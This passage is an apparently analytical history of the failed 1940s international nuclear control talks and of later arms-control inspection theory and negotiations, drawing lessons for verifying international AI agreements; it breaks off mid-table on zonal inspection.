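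The experts' technical objections had some force. The commission had already found that accounting at uranium separation plants was too imprecise to show whether material was missing, which was one reason it wanted an agency to run the plants. The Soviet rules for secret sites were also weak, because inspectors could investigate only when they had grounds for suspicion, and they might have to search to find any. Gromyko ridiculed searches without such grounds as "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State".

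He also accused the Americans of treating inspection as secondary now that Moscow had offered it. The Americans had been fairly consistent, as in March 1946 their consultants had rejected relying on inspection alone, but Gromyko had changed his mind since then.

Goldschmidt came to regret the reply he had helped to write. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept periodic inspection of plants they continue to own. By 1986, 127 such states had renounced the bomb on terms much like those the experts had dismissed. He thought his colleagues had been too attached to international ownership to start bargaining from the Soviet plan and seek a compromise on the American bombs later.

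The comparison supports Goldschmidt on inspection more than on the order of steps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm before inspection began, or by any fixed date afterwards. Goldschmidt doubts that either would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also suspects that Soviet leaders may have offered inspection because they knew their precondition made acceptance impossible. The majority could have tested this by offering to accept the inspection rules in return for a different timetable, but it never treated the Soviet plan as a basis for discussion.

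### The fuel inside the bombs

The two sides also disagreed about what it meant to get rid of a bomb. A bomb's core is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes huge plants. A state that takes a bomb apart but keeps the core can build another much faster than a state that has to start with ore.

The draft convention of 1946 required states to destroy their weapons. The Soviet delegation later proposed that states destroy both finished and unfinished weapons and use the fuel inside them only for peaceful purposes. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that most of the commission had agreed to the proposal, but had then given way to American pressure and avoided a decision. He asked how anyone could be serious about control while objecting to the peaceful use of bomb fuel.

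The majority used the word "disposal", which left several possibilities open. The Americans had reason to prefer it because their own advisers had not agreed that the bombs should be destroyed, so Soviet suspicion of the word was justified.

Yet the Soviet plan would have left the United States with more than the majority plan eventually would. It would have removed the weapons within months, but the fuel would have remained American property in American plants, with inspectors visiting from time to time. That would have left the means of replacing the weapons in national hands. The majority plan would also have removed the weapons and would have transferred the fuel to the agency, but nobody had set a date for either step. The commission had concluded that inspectors had almost no chance of detecting secret bomb-making itself, so any real safeguard had to stop governments from building up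 unauthorised stocks of fuel.

### Both conventions at once

On 17 May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission told the Security Council, at the start of its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), that it had reached an impasse and could not prepare a treaty. According to papers published by the US State Department, the American delegate Philip Jessup argued when the Council debated the report in June that Moscow had rejected the majority plan because it infringed national sovereignty, not because it would not work. Gromyko more or less agreed, saying that his government had no intention of letting foreigners control any branch of the Soviet economy, an objection that no change in the timetable could have met.

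When the General Assembly met in Paris that autumn, the Soviet Union gave up its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before control. On 25 September its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky proposed a ban together with a one-third cut in the armed forces of the five great powers. A separate Soviet draft resolution called for one convention on prohibition and another on control, which governments would sign and bring into force simultaneously.

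This was a real concession, because the Americans would no longer have had to accept the ban before the rules for inspectors existed. But the Soviet Union still did not accept international ownership or give up the veto. Even if the two conventions came into force on the same day, disarmament would also move faster than inspection. A government can dismantle a few dozen bombs in weeks, but an inspectorate has to hire staff, gain access and learn what normal operations look like. Groves had expected the whole transition to take at least five years. If the Soviet Union still wanted the bombs gone within three months, the United States would have disarmed long before the inspectors could tell it much.

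Supporters of the offer did not present it as a change of position. In the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, praised it as logical and coherent, but also said that setting up international cooperation before destroying the bombs would be "a reversal of the logical order of things". His speech offered little reassurance that Moscow now accepted control and disarmament together.

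The majority did not use the offer as the basis for a timetable. Instead, the Assembly passed a Canadian resolution that endorsed the commission's plan and asked the six governments that had sponsored the commission to consult on whether any basis for agreement existed. The Soviet delegation submitted another draft resolution in February 1949, but it failed.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, the date Wu gives for the explosion itself. When the UN General Assembly returned to international control in November, Vyshinsky repeated the Soviet case, and the American delegate John Hickerson replied that Moscow was again offering a ban with no effective means of enforcing it. But Hickerson also said that under the majority plan, the nuclear fuel would come out of American and Soviet weapons at the same time. The governments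 suspended their talks that month, still without a date for removing it.

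## Why the nuclear talks failed

The two usual explanations for the failure imply different behavior by the governments. If the obstacle was that nobody could inspect the Soviet Union well enough, experts in 1946 should have concluded that control would not work, and the Americans should have moved closer to naming a date for giving up their bombs as Moscow accepted more inspection. If the obstacle was the American monopoly, the Soviets should have objected mainly to the order of steps and become easier to deal with once they had a bomb of their own. Historians can now check much of this against the record of the talks and Soviet documents that nobody in the West could read at the time.

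### What inspectors could have found

The American consultants first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but they concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Wu sets out their reasons. Work on atomic power and work on bombs followed the same path for most of the way, so inspectors would have had to watch every step from the mine to the finished fuel. That would have required a great many experts in a fast-changing field, and the consultants doubted that such people would want to spend their careers as policemen. They also expected crowds of foreign inspectors to cause friction in any country, including their own, and thought that a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself. Better instruments would have done little to reduce the friction or the suspicion.

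The consultants were fairly optimistic about detection. They thought a secret programme large enough to be a threat would be so vast, from the mine to the bomb, that "the fact of this effort should be impossible to hide". Their confidence depended partly on their plan, under which inspectors who found a national plutonium plant would not have to ask what it was for.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission asked a committee of scientists whether control was feasible. The committee replied on 27 September 1946, in the UN's *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), that it found nothing in the available scientific facts to suggest that effective control was technologically impossible. It did not recommend a system or address whether governments would accept one. The commission approved the committee's work that December in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission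 to the Security Council* (1946).

The experts found that science did not rule out control, but this fell well short of showing that inspectors could find a hidden plant. The commission's political committee, which worked from the scientists' report, expected the search for secret plants to cause the sharpest conflict between a control agency's needs and national sovereignty.

Between 1946 and 1954, according to a historian whom Wu quotes, it was virtually impossible for a foreigner to enter the Soviet Union without being a diplomat or a Communist. The Americans had to judge the Soviet nuclear programme from outside, and they underestimated it. Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought in 1945 that Moscow might need twenty years to build a bomb. In 1948 he was still telling magazine readers that Russian industry used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. The Soviet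 test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

This is the best evidence for the capacity explanation, because the hidden programme that mattered most did stay hidden. However, it stayed hidden from people who could not enter the country, so it is unknown what inspectors with a right of access would have seen.

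The plan also had technical flaws that would have made it less secure than its designers believed. The consultants wanted to let nations run some reactors on "denatured" fuel, which they thought would be very hard to turn into bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it, which would have made it harder for the Authority to control raw materials. These flaws might have caused the agreement to fail later, but they were not the reason governments didn't sign it. Baruch presented the plan despite his doubts about denaturing.

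American officials also had a reason to keep their bombs that had nothing to do with checking Soviet plants, which is a further difficulty for the capacity explanation. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people. The Red Army had also shrunk, but by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures it still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the European mainland. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the American plan would have left the United States "naked". Even inspections that proved the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs would have left its army in place.

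When Moscow accepted some inspection in December 1946, and when it offered a detailed scheme in June 1947, the Americans did not move towards setting a date. This is also evidence against the capacity explanation, but it is weak, because the Soviet scheme had poor provisions for finding secret plants. The Americans could reasonably reply that they still lacked the inspection they needed.

### What the monopoly explains

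Moscow had good reason to doubt that the United States would ever disarm. The Americans had set no date for giving up their bombs and kept making more throughout the talks. In July 1946, less than a month after the UN commission first met, they also tested atomic weapons at Bikini Atoll. Wu thinks this may well have made American pledges look doubtful.

Congress sent mixed signals when it passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer. The Act banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it set punishments for passing on weapons data. But it also put a civilian commission in charge instead of the army, and it provided that an international control treaty would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. A cautious Soviet reader might have noticed that American legislators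 would have to approve that treaty first.

The American stockpile grew quickly during the talks. The 1946 figure below is Goldschmidt's estimate, and the others come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

| Date | American atomic bombs | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1946 | About half a dozen | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans |
| End of 1947 | 13 | The majority is considering the Soviet inspection scheme |
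| 1948 | 50 | The commission reports an impasse |
| 1949 | More than 100 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb and the talks stop |

The growth of the American stockpile shows how little the Soviets could rely on an undated promise to disarm. In 1946 the United States could have disarmed by giving up about six bombs, but three years later it would have had to give up more than a hundred. Most of this growth came after the talks had stalled, so it cannot explain why Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. The Soviets did not know how small the stockpile was then, because Washington kept the number secret.

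Soviet objections focused on the order of steps, as one would expect from the monopoly explanation. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made much the same criticism to Truman in July 1946. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both at once, and "after we have seen her cards we will decide" whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the agreement, having given up very little itself.

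Truman asked Wallace to leave the cabinet after Wallace argued publicly for closer cooperation with Moscow. Some later accounts describe the American timetable too favorably. *The Manhattan Project*, for example, describes the Baruch Plan as reducing the arsenal in "carefully defined stages", but nobody had defined a stage for giving up the bombs.

The monopoly explanation fits the events of 1949 less well. After the Soviet atomic test in August, the complaint that only one side had the bomb no longer applied, yet in November Vyshinsky repeated the Soviet case and the governments suspended the talks.

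The talks may have failed even after the first Soviet test because the Soviet Union was still far behind the United States, which had more than a hundred bombs. Later history gives this some support. Wu, writing in 1972, mentions that Moscow may have delayed talks on limiting strategic weapons until it had caught up. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other. If they are right, ending the American monopoly was not enough to make Moscow accept limits while it was still clearly behind.

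### The bomb Stalin had already ordered

Stalin's decisions cast doubt on the assumption, shared by both explanations, that the Soviet government might have signed on better terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Smirnov and Zubok's *Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death* describes the task he set as liquidating the American atomic monopoly.

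The Soviet bomb programme was an enormous commitment for a country that had just been through a ruinous war. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that it cost more than the American programme. Soviet physicists had done work comparable to that of the Americans before the German invasion interrupted it. After the war Stalin decided to copy the American method, with help from his spies and from the Americans themselves. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project, partly to mark out what its scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

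The Carnegie Endowment (2005) suggests that Stalin refused the Baruch Plan because he was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead. The last two reasons are plausible, but Stalin was not close to a bomb in 1946. He was three years from a test and could not have been sure of succeeding, since his engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale.

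Holloway's evidence comes from cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the last three months of 1946, which help explain why the Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. He wanted the delegation to end its "passive defense". About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control, and he suggested adding a point about special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the addition two days later.

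The cables show that both men followed the talks closely, and that they adopted inspection at least partly because opposing it looked bad. Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Stalin wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from their bomb, so he needed a reasonable alternative to propose to the United Nations.

The most direct testimony comes from Gromyko. Forty years later he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin well understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". People usually quote this as proof that the talks were hopeless, and it does suggest that, but it also suggests that the American monopoly was Stalin's reason. Gromyko was speaking long afterwards and may not have known Stalin's private intentions. Still, his account suggests that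 Stalin's determination and the American refusal to set a date were not entirely separate causes.

### How historians divide the blame

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko drew on American and Soviet archives for their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their argument, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb to defeat socialism, and would stop at nothing to get his own. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but found that pursuing it would ruin him politically, especially once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies. On this view, neither leader could have made the agreement work, for reasons that had little to do with the plan's staging.

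Wu puts much more weight on American conduct in her study for Congress. She finds that officials in Washington designed a plan they thought would work and hardly considered whether the Soviet Union could accept it. They expected the technical facts to persuade everyone, and they overestimated how long their monopoly would last. She also allows that Moscow may have entered the talks only for propaganda. Writing in 1972, she could not tell, because nobody outside the Soviet government knew for certain how it had reached its decisions.

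The accounts differ partly because historians had different evidence. Those with only American papers could identify American mistakes but had to guess at Soviet ones. Historians have put more of the blame on Stalin since Soviet documents became available, though Zaidi and Dafoe still complain that there is little historical work on the Soviet side.

Wu discusses a more hopeful possibility, raised in Joseph Lieberman's 1970 book on the negotiations. If the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, Soviet leaders might have felt safe enough to admit foreign inspectors. Wu thought nobody could prove or disprove this. It looks less likely now, because a government can admit some inspectors without being willing to close its bomb programme.

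Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough separate causes to happen even if one had been absent. They also say that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. This seems too strong for Baruch's own staff, who were still arguing in private in August about which body should decide when the United States had to disarm. They would not have needed to settle that question if they had been negotiating only for propaganda.

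### Ownership, the veto and American politics

A Soviet government with a hundred bombs could have objected to foreign ownership just as easily, so the objection did not depend on the American monopoly. Some of the American planners knew how much they were asking of the Soviet Union. During the drafting of the consultants' report, John McCloy wondered whether the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society", and Acheson had to discourage the idea. Lieberman writes that the consultants expected Soviet acceptance to cause something like another revolution in Russia. He doubts that Moscow would have thought a share in atomic energy was worth such a change when it knew it could build a bomb in three or four years.

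The majority kept insisting on ownership after the Soviet Union had accepted regular inspection, because it did not believe that inspection alone would work. These technical doubts contributed to the failure by leading the majority to ask for something the Soviet Union was especially unlikely to give.

The veto probably mattered less than the amount of argument about it suggests. Bechhoefer thought that Baruch's stand let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", since it turned a discussion of atomic control into a quarrel about the United Nations. In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control agency should decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and nobody pressed them to say which cases. Wu blames Baruch for missing this opening, although Baruch had resigned by then. Even if the two sides had settled the veto, they would still have disagreed about who should own the plants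 and when the bombs should be eliminated.

Domestic politics gave Truman little room to offer better terms. Support for international control was lower in opinion polls whenever the question mentioned bomb secrets. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 made the public even more protective of them. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and he soon regretted it. The scientists who cared most about international control spent much of that year lobbying over the Atomic Energy Act instead. These pressures help explain why the Americans never named a date, but they do not explain the Soviet programme, which began earlier.

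Cold War rivalry does not by itself explain why the talks failed, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when they were still rivals. The rivalry did make every concession look more dangerous, particularly after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began in mid-1948. But by 1972 both countries had large arsenals, and neither had to accept foreign ownership of its nuclear facilities.

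### Would a date have changed the result?

If Truman had promised in 1946 that the United States would dismantle its last bomb by January 1950, provided that inspectors were at work inside the Soviet Union by 1948, he would have answered the best Soviet argument. He would also have given up fairly little, since the United States had so few bombs.

Stalin would still have had several reasons to refuse. He would have had to believe the promise, trust a commission with an American majority to judge whether he had met the conditions, and first stop his own programme or at least expose it to inspectors. If the agreement had then collapsed in 1949, the Americans would still have had people who had built bombs, while the Soviet Union would have lost three years.

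Nobody made such an offer, so the best available test is the Soviet offer of September 1948 to bring prohibition and control into force together. This removed much of the formal dispute over which should come first, but the talks still made no progress. If order had been the main obstacle, the two sides should at least have started bargaining over dates.

The test has limits. The offer came from the side that was behind, so it does not show how Moscow would have answered a dated promise from Washington. It also came late, during the Berlin blockade and less than a year before the first Soviet test. It is unclear how far Soviet policy had changed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a draft directive from that November to the Soviet delegation, about a proposal to give countries quotas for atomic production. The delegates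 were to reply that quotas were no use without a prohibition of atomic weapons. This reply is compatible with bringing in both conventions at once, but it does not suggest that the Soviet government was seeking a compromise.

The evidence suggests that Stalin's decision to have his own bomb was the cause of failure that no disarmament timetable was likely to remove. We can be highly confident of this because he made the decision before the talks began and kept to it throughout, and his papers show no sign that he considered anything else. It is also fairly certain that the lack of a date for American disarmament was a serious obstacle, since even a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement would have had good reason to refuse one that required him to reveal his uranium and give up his programme while the Americans decided when to disarm.

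The lack of inspection capacity ranks third among the causes. It was a real problem and would have become more serious if the United States had begun to disarm, but the talks failed before they reached the stage where inadequate inspection could have ended them. This judgement is less certain than the other two because the majority's demand for international ownership grew out of its doubts about inspection.

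A firm date for American disarmament would therefore probably not have produced an agreement. It might have raised the chance somewhat above the one in fifty that Goldschmidt saw in June 1947, but it is hard to see how it could have raised it to one in ten. Offering a date might still have been worthwhile, because a Soviet refusal would have shown other governments, and later historians, whether the timetable was Moscow's real objection.

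### What the case can teach about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI, but they are cautious about drawing conclusions from one case because a single large shock, such as the death of a leader, might have changed the outcome. They therefore focus more on how people behaved along the way than on the talks' failure.

Within a year of Hiroshima, proposals for international control of nuclear weapons that would normally have seemed naive became the official policy of the United States, the most powerful country in the world. Hard-headed officials supported them, though often only as long as the country did not have to give up much. Scientists had great influence over the plan but understood the politics poorly. Secrecy hampered discussion within the American government and damaged trust between the United States and the Soviet Union.

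Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better organised policymaking would have saved international control, because two problems were inherent in the situation. The two sides could disagree about how much each stage would help each side, and monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Their list of changes that might have led to agreement includes a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, equal military strength, and leaders who looked much further ahead, but not better instruments or a better timetable.

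Some of these conditions may be more favourable for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their relations are less zero-sum. Other differences make AI harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, it is already used across the economy, and AI activities are harder to verify than nuclear ones.

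They also point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI in how much a state gains by adding to what it already has. Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. The United States and the Soviet Union both eventually reached that position, and if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, this made their later treaties possible. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state. A country that is behind in AI might therefore reach its rival's earlier level and still have the same reason to refuse a freeze.

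## How inspection can weaken the state that is inspected

The nuclear talks of the 1940s ended before any inspector had entered the Soviet Union, so they cannot show how much inspection would have weakened it. Other negotiations give a better idea. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states limit so few of their weapons mainly because inspection can weaken the state that is inspected.

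### When a deal can hold

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often save most of what they spend on arms by agreeing to the outcome that an arms race would have produced. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect it.

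Inspectors learn more than what they came to check. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspection under a deal must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a game. In each round, one state can secretly try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the other state detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be what the deal saves the two sides together by sparing them an arms race or a war, and *G* what the cheat would gain from success, compared with being punished. Leaving out a small discount for waiting a round, inspection can deter cheating if

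[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most a cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the other state detects it or because it succeeds and the new weapons become known. Suppose the deal saves 100, and an attempt costs 5 and succeeds one time in ten. To deter cheating, the other state must detect at least 28% of failed attempts if success is worth 400, and at least 67% if it is worth 750.

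Inspection can become too thorough for the two states to agree to it, because it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, what the inspecting state could gain by exploiting the openness and what the inspected state could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming add up to more than peace can offer the two of them. If that point is a detection rate of 50%, the states in the example can agree when success is worth 400, but not when it is worth 750.

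An agreement is possible if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. When spies and satellites provide enough information to deter it, the states do not need inspectors and can avoid the risk of admitting them.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, the slow side would learn of a breakout at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. But this holds only because the states in the model agree not to build new weapons, so the slow side gives up nothing it already has. A state that leads in AI and scraps its chips does give something up, so the time it has to respond still matters even when inspection is perfect and harmless.

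Some weapons are harder than others to inspect for without exposing a state's other secrets. Inspectors have to look in more places if the weapon is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for civilian goods, and each visit reveals more if the weapon is kept among other secrets. Enrichment plants are large and few, whereas a government could assemble warheads at any of many military bases and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on making bomb fuel is therefore easier to verify safely than a ban on turning the fuel into bombs.

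States can sometimes avoid intrusive inspections by banning more. If governments had banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, they could have monitored the ban from outside, because they would not have had to tell military factories from civilian ones. But the ban would have done far too much economic damage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma states face in trying to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Capping all large AI training runs, whatever their purpose, would sacrifice some of those civilian uses for a rule that is easier to check.

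### Warships, missiles and Saddam Hussein's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, chosen to differ in their weapons and governments.

| Proposed limit | Could rivals check it from outside? | What inspectors might also have learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, construction took years in open yards | Inspectors not needed | Naval treaties |
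| Armies and air forces, same period | No, civilian aircraft and conscripts were easy to convert | How poorly stocked Britain was | No treaty |
| Soviet and American missiles, 1964 | No | Details of warheads | No treaty |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Inspectors not needed | SALT I agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No, the launchers moved | Little, once both sides had narrowed the inspections | INF Treaty |
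| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991 to 2003 | No | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | Disputed inspections, then war |

The negotiations that led to the INF Treaty show how states can redesign an inspection to reveal less. The United States first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at home either. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, so American engineers devised a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet politicians overruled their generals, one of whom had warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how disorganised the Soviet divisions were. Warmer relations under Mikhail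 Gorbachev may also have helped, and it is unclear from this case how much each factor contributed.

Iraq provides the most direct evidence of a government's motives for resisting inspection. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that concealed the programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspection posed to the regime. Washington took their obstruction as evidence that they were hiding weapons.

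Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that, without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and so had other things to hide. The paper cites the Iraq Survey Group, which later searched the country at modest cost, as proof that inspectors could have settled the matter. But that group worked after the invasion, under American military occupation.

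### Governments that do not want a deal

Sceptics doubt the theory's assumption that both governments would prefer a safe agreement to an arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit the capabilities they need for their political goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be open to making a deal before anyone works out how to enforce it. Stalin's decision to build a bomb whatever happened at the United Nations fits this objection better than it fits the theory.

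The institute also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. This complaint is a more serious problem for the model, in which a state that catches another cheating always punishes it. If a government hesitates to punish, better inspection may not deter anyone. John Hancock had the same doubt in 1946.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by agreement. That explains why the leader would sign, but the laggard would have to accept staying behind.

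Vaynman has since put more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. This uncertainty may also help explain why some treaties have intrusive inspection and others have very little.

Governments' public statements about inspection are weak evidence for any of these views. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe at home, because they expected Moscow to refuse and wanted to look reasonable. Private papers are more reliable, and they show that officials on both sides took the security risk seriously. The theory therefore seems better at explaining which weapons willing governments can limit than why governments are unwilling.

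### Secrets and targets

In 1951 the CIA estimated what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from inspecting the other's armed forces. It thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, but that the United States would learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. It recommended limits on inspection, partly to prevent "premature disclosure in an earlier phase of information reserved for a later phase".

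An American government paper of 1963 concluded that the Soviet Union's main worry about inspectors was military, because access to its territory might reveal targets and make a strike on its weapons more effective. This danger is greater for a smaller arsenal. A rival that learns the positions of ten missiles may be able to destroy them all at once, but if there are a thousand, many will probably survive even if the rival knows where they all are.

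Inspection can also reveal that a state is weaker than others believe. Britain opposed inspection in the early 1930s because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Inspection can therefore harm the leader and the laggard at different speeds. A leader whose secrets leak loses its advantage over months or years as the rival uses them, and it cannot undo the leak. A laggard whose sites become known may lose them in a single attack, but it can sometimes reduce the danger by moving them. Each will want to postpone the disclosure that would harm it most. Coe and Vaynman show that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for even one side.

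AI agreements would divide the security risks of inspection in much the same way. American data centres hold model weights and training methods that China could copy. A list of Chinese data centres would give the United States targets for sabotage, and a count of their chips would show how long China needed to catch up. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off between verification and security the central political challenge for some agreements, so they want tools that can confirm compliance without exposing what a data centre is doing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out this security risk.

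### The sentence that McCloy dropped

Diplomats tried to solve the problem by tying inspection to the amount of disarmament. In a 1959 proposal to the United Nations, the Soviet Union noted that states would have to admit foreigners to military sites while they still had forces to protect. It suggested making inspection more intrusive as states disarmed.

In 1961 John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, discussed the question with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin in talks on "general and complete disarmament". This would leave states with only the forces they needed for order at home and for a United Nations peace force. The State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30* reported that the Soviets suspected the Americans of wanting separate measures that would control armaments without abolishing them. According to the summary of the Wilson Center's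 *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told McCloy in July that he favoured staged reductions with matching verification.

By September the two governments had agreed on much more than Baruch and Gromyko had. The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, which Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent to the United Nations, provided for disarmament in stages with time limits. States would begin a new stage only after a review confirmed that they had completed the last one and that any extra verification arrangements were ready. No state should gain a military advantage at any point. Inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary" for effective verification.

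The American draft had said that inspectors should check the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed, but the Americans removed that sentence because it was the only one Zorin would not accept. In their *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised President Kennedy to drop it. They thought refusing a whole agreement over one sentence would look like a pretext, and a separate letter could preserve the American position. They also wanted officials to warn journalists that disarmament was not "just around the corner".

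The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records that the argument resumed in public two months later. Zorin said his government accepted control over disarmament but not over the remaining forces, because that would be "legalized espionage". He pointed out that the first stage of the American plan would cut each side's forces to 2.1 million, while inspection would cover everything they had left. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, replied that under the Soviet scheme states would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private".

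Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles, agrees to keep 700, and destroys 300 while inspectors watch. If it actually had 1,500, it still has 1,200, more than it declared at the start. Inspectors can discover this only by examining the remaining missiles, which requires knowing where they are. Stevenson was therefore right that watching weapons being destroyed proved little, but Zorin was also right that counting the rest would help an enemy target them.

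American intelligence had estimated in September that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles able to reach the United States, but Zorin told the committee that everyone knew it was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have revealed how weak the Soviet force was, as well as where to attack it.

The two sides disagreed only about the transition to disarmament. Khrushchev had offered to accept Western proposals on control if the West accepted his programme for complete disarmament, and a state with no major weapons left would have had much less to hide. But neither side could disarm completely without first going through stages in which it was still partly armed and partly open to inspection.

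### Opening the country zone by zone

Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a compromise, which the United States included as an option in the draft treaty outline it presented in April 1962. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each zone contained, but not where they were. The other side would choose a zone, and the state would then reveal where the weapons in it were. Inspectors would check those locations and search the zone for anything undeclared. The zone would stay open to inspection, and more zones would open as the state destroyed more arms, until inspectors could go everywhere.

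If a country has ten zones and three contain violations, the other side has a 30% chance of finding a violation by inspecting one zone at random. If it inspects three, the chance that all of them are clean is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 29%, so it has about a 71% chance of finding a violation while seven zones stay closed.

| Zones opened | Chance of finding a violation if three zones contain one | Chance if only one zone contains one | Zones still closed |
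|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 71% | 30% | 7 |
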